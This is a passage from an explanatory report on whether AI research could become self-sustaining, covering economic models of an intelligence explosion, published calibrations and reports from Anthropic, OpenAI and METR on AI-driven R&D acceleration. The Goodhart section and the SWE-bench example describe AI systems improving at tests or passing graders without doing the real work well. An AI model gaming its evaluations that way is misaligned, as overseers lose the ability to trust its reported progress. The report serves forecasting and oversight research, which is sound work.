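| No transfer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Each round makes the next 20% shorter | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 | 410 | 3,362 |
| The same, but only for half of each job | 1,000 | 900 | 820 | 756 | 705 | 4,181 |

Without transfer between jobs, pooling gives a model only the combined skills of its copies. A model that could do 5,000 jobs would be extraordinary, and some people might call it superintelligent, but its gains would not compound, because it would have learned the last thousand jobs no faster than the first thousand.

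With transfer, every round makes the next one shorter, so the gains compound. If the 20% saving continued forever, the model could learn any number of jobs in 5,000 hours, which is impossible if each job takes even a few hours to learn. The last row is more realistic because it assumes that half of the original hours go on things no other job can teach, such as a firm's clients and the quirks of its software. Each round then takes at least 500 hours, so learning gets at most twice as fast, and the improvement from each round shrinks as learning approaches that limit.

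A saving of 20% per round may be optimistic. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training in one domain improved performance in another in only two of six pairings, and negative transfer would make later rounds longer. But developers could pool lessons during a round, such as every week, so that copies that were still learning could benefit from each other.

### Local knowledge, rare lessons and slow feedback

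This example depends heavily on how much of a job is local, which Patel thinks people underestimate. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train an image classifier for this. Patel argued that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build one training pipeline for how a particular lab prepares its slides and then another for the lab's next small task. What a copy learned from those slides might also be useless in other labs.

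Some lessons are private as well. Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions and may withhold their best models from those who refuse. That could give developers the data, but it would not make local knowledge more useful elsewhere. A customer could have its own version of the weights, but this is expensive because a model runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once. In an August 2026 essay, Patel estimates that the best number for DeepSeek V3 is more than 2,400 simultaneous requests. A large company might generate that much traffic, but a single user with personal weights could pay a hundred times as much for computing.

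More copies may also bring less and less new information. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. Whether he is right depends on how much rare events matter. If a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting some situation in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will meet it, and at least one of 10,000 almost certainly will. If the chance is one in a million, it takes a million copies to reach the same 63%. A huge fleet could therefore keep finding new things, but it would see the rarest of them only once or twice. Current training methods are bad at learning from so few examples, so extra copies would add the most in the cases that are hardest to learn from.

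Greenblatt also notes that a method that learned from very few examples might need a lot of computing power for each one. In that case, even solving continual learning would not lead to rapid gains.

Feedback can be slow too. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a coding problem and compare the results within hours. But nobody can rerun a court case or an election, and a new business may take years to succeed or fail. A thousand copies could each run a business at the same time, but if each outcome took two years, they would get only five rounds of feedback in a decade.

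Patel suggests that models might get around this by "dreaming", which means building simulations of their work and practising in them. His example is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. It can do this because it plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. He calls the idea speculative, since a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

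### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies cannot avoid these delays by improving their models in private. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at its tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

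Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, AI companies have plenty of text about the work but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency would not help where the relevant data do not exist. Simulations would not fill the gap either, because an AI that has never done a task cannot check whether it has simulated it correctly. Some information, such as which product customers will choose, does not exist anywhere until they choose.

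As evidence, Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. So scores can overstate usefulness even in programming, where testing is unusually easy. But the maintainers would accept the rest, so a flawed test can still push a model in a useful direction.

Reed agrees with Patel's 2025 essay that deployment could drive progress. In the alternative, which Forethought defends and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also describes, AI first develops a sample-efficient algorithm. Reed replies that automated researchers could not tell which algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test the candidates on.

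This is probably the weakest part of Reed's case. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists tests that need no customers, such as measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. An algorithm that did well on many such tests would probably learn faster in an office too, although games give much clearer feedback than most jobs. Reed is more convincing about knowledge that exists only in the outside world. Even a very efficient algorithm would have to be deployed to find out what a firm's customers want, though the delay might be very short if it could learn what it needed in a week.

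### Which comes first

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Patel mainly about the order of events. He expected AI to automate AI research first and then solve continual learning much sooner than people would have, and he gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. In his scenario, the first solution is crude. Developers fine-tune the model every week, and later every day, on data that increasingly come from the model's own work.

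That December, Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would find an algorithm that people had sought for decades. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years and to arrive in stages. He thought rivals would copy each stage, so no company would get far ahead. By August 2026 he predicted that the leader's advantage would grow, because the best model would get the most use and therefore the most experience. A rival that copies the leader's method does not get its customer sessions, though it could still distil some of the resulting skills from the answers of the leader's model.

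In November, Patel adopted a view close to Kokotajlo's on the order of events. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, through the automation of AI research. He still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, but he argues that AI research has enough measurable goals for them to make rapid progress anyway. If he is right, AI progress could accelerate before any deployed copies pool what they learn, and the speed of that acceleration would depend on how much each research advance speeds up the next.

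## When improvement in AI research would sustain itself

Patel's forecast depends on the fourth premise, that each advance in AI research speeds up later research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next advance. Economists have long studied this balance in other technologies, and several have recently applied their models to AI.

### Good's argument and the step it omits

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the original argument for an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

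Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because each machine may be harder to design than the last. If a machine is twice as good at design as its predecessor but its successor takes four times as much work to design, progress slows. According to a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, it is very plausible that machine design has the kind of diminishing returns seen in chess. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow only slightly faster than linearly. Nobody knows whether machine design works like this, but Good's conclusion holds only if it doesn't.

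A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows how the same loop can slow down or accelerate. At first, one AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems, which then work on the next doubling.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Systems at work | Months per doubling |
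| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing down | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both rows. The number of systems doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more. Taken literally, the second row reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. As Ord points out, something would stop the real process before then, but the model could still describe a long stretch of it.

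### From the Jones model to a feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as A rises.

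The exponent 1 − β is an elasticity, the percentage change in Ȧ caused by a 1% rise in A. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate Ȧ/A falls as A rises. Studies of software and AI algorithms agree that human researchers alone would not produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

AI adds a second route from A back to Ȧ. Better algorithms make models more capable for the same training compute, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so the total is

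total elasticity = (1 − β) + (response of Ȧ to capability) × (response of capability to A)

Progress accelerates without more researchers or chips if this total elasticity, E, exceeds one. The threshold is one because the growth rate of efficiency is the speed of improvement divided by the current level of efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the speed must more than double for the growth rate to rise. Each doubling multiplies the speed by 2^E and the growth rate by 2^(E−1).

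Suppose 1 − β is 0.4 and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.6%. If 1% more capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.5%, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the speedup is 1.5% instead, the loop adds 0.9 and the total is 1.3. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

| Total elasticity | Speed after efficiency doubles | Growth rate after efficiency doubles | Months per doubling |
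| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 0.81 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |
| 1.3 | × 2.46 | × 1.23 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 |

AI speeds up research in the first row too, but not enough to stop progress from slowing down. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.81, compared with 0.66 without the loop.

### What a one-off distillation gain changes

Cunningham and colleagues do not apply their model to distillation. What follows is an inference from their equations, not one of their results.

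Suppose a better way of combining specialists doubles algorithmic efficiency overnight, when this doubling would otherwise have taken 12 months. With researchers and chips fixed, the speed of improvement depends only on the current level of efficiency, so the developer has jumped a year ahead on the same path. The next doubling takes 14.8 months if the total elasticity is 0.7 and 9.7 months if it is 1.3, just as it would have without the jump. Every later milestone arrives a year early, but the jump doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down.

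A high recovery rate, such as the 97% that Liang and colleagues achieved, is therefore evidence about the level of efficiency, not the elasticity. Distillation would have to strengthen one of the links in the loop to change the elasticity. A model that could both write code and interpret experiments might get more research done with each further gain in capability than separate specialists could, but nobody has measured this.

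### Narrow and broad capability

The model so far treats capability as a single number, although AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without getting better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms and is the only kind that is part of the loop, from broad capability, which affects the rest of the economy.

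Hu and colleagues found poor transfer between domains in most of their pairings. Poor transfer need not stop AI research from accelerating, but it could keep the gains from spreading to other work.

Broad capability will accelerate as well only if its response to better algorithms does not weaken too quickly. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this, the superelasticity, which is the percentage change in that response when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability accelerates only if the total elasticity and the superelasticity add up to more than one. Suppose they are 1.3 and −0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate of efficiency by 23% but cuts the response of broad capability by 29%. Since 1.23 × 0.71 is 0.87, the growth of broad capability slows by 13% with each doubling, even though algorithms improve ever faster.

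A narrow acceleration would probably show up first in work that computers can check, such as software, games and formal mathematics. The futurist Ramez Naam expects superhuman systems in these fields but says they would not automatically have superhuman judgement elsewhere.

The two kinds of capability are not sharply distinct. A system optimized to improve its benchmark scores might discover a sample-efficient learning algorithm, which would help with almost everything. Or it might get better only at its tests, as Reed predicts, and the loop could then stall even within AI research.

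### Bottlenecks in people, data and compute

Elasticities can fall as AI improves, because a shortage of one input limits the value of the others. Suppose a research project takes ten days and AI learns to do eight days of the work instantly. The project now takes two days, and it can't go any faster until AI can also do some of the remaining work. A shortage of data can similarly weaken the loop by limiting how much capability improves when algorithms get better.

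Computing power for experiments may be a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other development. A million automated researchers could have far more ideas than the available chips could test.

It is unclear how much extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that Whitfill and Wu got contradictory answers from the same study. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour could replace computing fairly easily. When they counted experiments at the largest scale, it was −0.10, effectively zero, which means that labour could not replace computing at all.

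Forethought suggests several ways around the problem. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

These remedies would work less well if the best new algorithms only help at large scale, and much past progress seems to have been of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They traced a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on scale, which leaves a factor of only 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show why this matters:

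capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. Without more chips, progress stops. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of what they had.

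### The time needed for each generation

Training a new model can take months, which limits how fast the loop can run. Forethought thinks developers could gradually shorten training. For example, if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a training run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute.

Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the "generation time". He shows that, even in theory, capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without the generation time shrinking this way. If Ȧ = A log A, for example, the growth rate keeps rising but A is finite at every date. Such growth could still be very fast, so an intelligence explosion in the looser sense could happen without a mathematical singularity.

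*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a formula for how much the delay matters. The formula divides the strength of the feedback by β, the rate at which research gets harder, and small gains amplify themselves if this ratio is above one. In the example with a total elasticity of 1.3, the loop contributes 0.9 and β is 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5. If each generation takes six months, an initial gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however many researchers and chips the developer adds.

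In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but does not change the ratio. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary.

The threshold may apply to the industry as a whole rather than to single companies. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own research, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gets 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools or people changing jobs, the ratio for the pair is 1.1.

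### Temporary growth spurts

AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by 82%. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%. Progress could accelerate while the second process still used a large share of the compute, then stall until AI learned to improve the first.

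Some processes also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour diminished much more slowly, and human contributors estimated that their work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of how a large automated laboratory would do, but a growth spurt would produce this pattern.

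A spurt could also end because researchers exhaust the ideas in a whole research paradigm. In one of Burtsev's examples, research gets harder as capability approaches a limit. If the feedback strength stayed at 5, the ratio would fall from 2.5 at the start to 1.25 halfway to the limit and 0.5 four-fifths of the way there. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another spurt.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, which the definition of a software intelligence explosion leaves out. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips, data and experiments. This could sustain an acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. The revenue loop would be slower, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them.

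### How fast algorithms have been improving

Measuring the loop requires an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli collect several estimates, which differ widely.

| What the researchers measured | Improvement per year |
| --- | --- |
| Compute to pretrain a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| The same for small models and for the largest models | 1.5× and 2.5× |
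| The part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale | 1.1× |
| Compute to reach a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5× |
| Compute to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× |
| Pretraining and later training together, two estimates | 3.5× and 10× |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the estimates include. Pretraining estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other later stages, which have become more important. Gundlach and colleagues inferred the figure for running open models from prices over a short period, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

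The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Unadjusted prices are a poor guide because some of that fall comes from distilling large models into smaller ones, which moves part of the cost from running a model to training it.

### A calibration from how researchers use AI now

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into three factors that researchers can, at least in principle, measure:

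loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The loop sustains acceleration if its strength is above 1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

The estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points, and the estimate relies on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. When the return to research is 1, doubling efficiency must double research effort for growth to keep its pace, so each point on the index must add about 15% to research effort.

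To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. Engineers at its developer, Anthropic, more recently estimated that it made them four times as productive. This gives

ln 4/16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The loop strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, where 6.5 is the number of points the index rises when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

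The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work and because labour is only one input to research. A lower figure would make the loop even weaker. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent figure would be 17%, which is above the threshold.

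The result also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, with the other inputs unchanged, the return to research would be 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough for improvement to sustain itself. If efficiency had grown by a factor of 1.5 a year, the threshold would be about 42%. The calibration is a reasonable reading of the central estimates, but the data cannot rule out the opposite conclusion.

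### A calibration that assumes full automation

Forethought's 2025 report starts from a later point, when AI can do every part of AI research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of automated researchers, so the main unknown is the return to research. The report defines this as r, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. If r is constant and researchers do not duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes

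2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer, and at r = 3 it takes only 63% as long.

The most relevant historical estimate, from image recognition, is about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because the historical figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments and researchers in a software explosion would not.

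Both adjustments are judgement calls, and each is about as large as the gap between the estimate and the threshold. The final range therefore supports the view that an explosion is possible but gives no strong reason to expect one.

Progress could be very fast even below the threshold. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year before slowing further. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from all sources, including new chips.

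### A calibration that separates capability from efficiency

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating research labour as one quantity. Doing so would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough weak AI systems could replace a strong one.

His model divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result and none of which can fully replace another. AI progress has two effects. Greater capability increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and greater efficiency increases how much work each chip does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

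- **If only efficiency improves,** AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, and their work sets the pace.
- **If only capability improves,** a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of automated labour does not grow.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each of the two, which must be above one for improvement to sustain itself. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

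Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do 60% of the work it could not do before. On these estimates, capability returns are 3.45.

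The 60% estimate is based on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, the estimate falls to about 30%. Capability returns would still be about 1.4, so this weakness matters less than it appears. A bigger problem is that METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much research has neither.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and both returns were above one in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the evidence and because the model leaves things out. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

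Tadepalli's most important omission is computing power for experiments; he counts only staff as research input. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates he uses, also calculate a version that includes experimental computing, in which the logarithm of research input grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Efficiency returns would then be 0.92/1.15, or 0.80, which is too low for an explosion.

Even with returns of 1.07, progress would accelerate only gently at first. By Forethought's formula, each doubling of efficiency would take about 96% as long as the previous one. After ten doublings, software would be a thousand times as efficient, but progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast as at the start.

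### Why the calibrations differ

Much of the disagreement between these three calibrations comes from different assumptions about how much of the research AI does. When AI does all of it, a 1% rise in efficiency increases research effort by 1%. In the recent past, people did most of the work, and the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that a 1% rise in efficiency increased research effort by only 0.56%.

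| | Who does the research | Effect of 1% more efficiency on research effort | Loop strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People using AI | 0.56% | 0.56 |
| Tadepalli | AI does a growing share | 1% in the long run | 1.07 |
| Forethought | AI alone | 1% | 0.5 to 2 |

Tadepalli's long-run figure assumes that capability keeps improving fast enough. The first two rows are compatible because the loop can be too weak now and still cross the threshold as AI takes over more of the research. Full automation would not guarantee this, since it raises the effect on research effort to 1% but leaves the return to research uncertain.

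Naam is more pessimistic and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, if he measures it on the same scale as Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate would have to rise by a factor of only 1.8. Naam gives a lot of weight to evidence that models do much worse on real research tasks inside AI companies than on benchmarks. This evidence is a good reason to doubt estimates based on time horizons, including Tadepalli's. It is less relevant to Forethought's question, because Forethought assumes a fully automated researcher, and a system that often needs human help is not one yet.

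The choice of historical data explains some of the remaining differences. Forethought relies mostly on older fields such as image recognition and chess, where researchers have long records of effort and progress. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running language models. This is closer to what determines the number of automated researchers, but the data cover less than two years. All these studies use data from periods when the supply of chips was growing rapidly. A software explosion would have to continue without that growth, and it is hard to tell from historical data how much progress came from better ideas and how much from more experiments.

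An AI company could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. If teams with ten times as much AI labour but the same number of chips made little extra progress, compute would be a serious bottleneck. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more their teams could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

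## What companies and forecasters report so far

No AI company seems to have published results from the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI publish other figures about AI's role in their research, but most of these show only that AI does more of the work, not that research is going faster or that models need less data to learn.

### How much of the work AI does

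Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, by its own count, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. This share is a weak measure of research speed because writing code is only one step in research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the bottleneck at Anthropic is now human code review.

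Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development, not just coding, that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A constant upward bias in them would inflate the level but not create the upward trend. The bigger limitation is that the index measures work rather than results. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the arrival of better models, for instance if people would have done that work just as quickly.

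OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that often fails could still meet it.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as an hour spent on a discovery.

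A second report in the *Research acceleration* series followed in November. Use had grown much faster than success.

| OpenAI's figures | Earlier | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| The same at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
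| Success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are more informative than spending because researchers had to weigh agents against other resources.

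### What the success rates measure

OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring research than its spending figures do, but they depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in this choice may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

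Suppose researchers delegate 20 monitoring jobs, 40 launches and 40 coding jobs. At these rates, agents complete about 40 of the 100. If researchers later delegate 50 monitoring jobs, 30 launches and 20 coding jobs, agents complete 55, even though the model is no better. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the actual improvement came from this kind of change in the mix of jobs.

In the September report, more than half of the agents' four-to-eight-hour tasks that an AI classifier judged successful had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

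Compounding depends more on who comes up with the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher reported having the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a few interviews, but they suggest that AI's contribution to ideas is small and may be growing.

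OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical". The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach "High", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the tests, which include finding out why an experiment failed, speeding up NanoGPT training, and improving an existing language model within a fixed budget of time and compute. The last of these comes closest to testing whether AI can make the next model better. But all of the tests measure performance on set tasks, and other bottlenecks may limit a laboratory's progress.

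### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

The closest outside look at research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

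Much of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Several estimates of the acceleration use it.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | |
| METR, November report | 1.9× | 1.5–2.8× |
| Anthropic, system card for Mythos 5.2 | 1.88× | 1.62–2.28× |

These figures rely on overlapping scores from the same company, so they are not independent confirmations. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had trained but not released.

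Those extra models matter because a one-time jump can look like faster progress for a while. If an index normally rises by 14 points a year, a sudden jump of 7 points followed by the usual trend gives a gain of 14 points after six months, and so does doubling the yearly rate to 28 points. After a year the gains differ, at 21 and 28 points. Anthropic had previously reported a jump, but in the Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it says that a change of slope now fits the scores better.

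A jump would be like the one-off distillation gain in the previous section, which brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. A change of slope is stronger evidence that AI helps research, but a steeper slope that stays constant means steady growth at a higher rate. Progress accelerates only if the slope keeps rising, and one year of data can't show whether it will.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If that is a share of the extra speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A software intelligence explosion requires progress to speed up even with a fixed supply of chips, and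 METR's claim does not show that it would have.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 2 is also a reason to distrust the self-reported fourfold figure in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration.

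The lower figure has problems too. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders cannot examine most of METR's best evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

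OpenAI has invited METR and three other organisations to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so their work may not test OpenAI's figures on research speed.

### Whether progress has doubled because of AI

The distinction between total acceleration and AI's contribution to it matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a new capability requires stronger precautions. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI use that doubles the pace of progress. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and still held that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research.

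Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's data can't support such confidence. When the company refitted its trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR also read the evidence as showing Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

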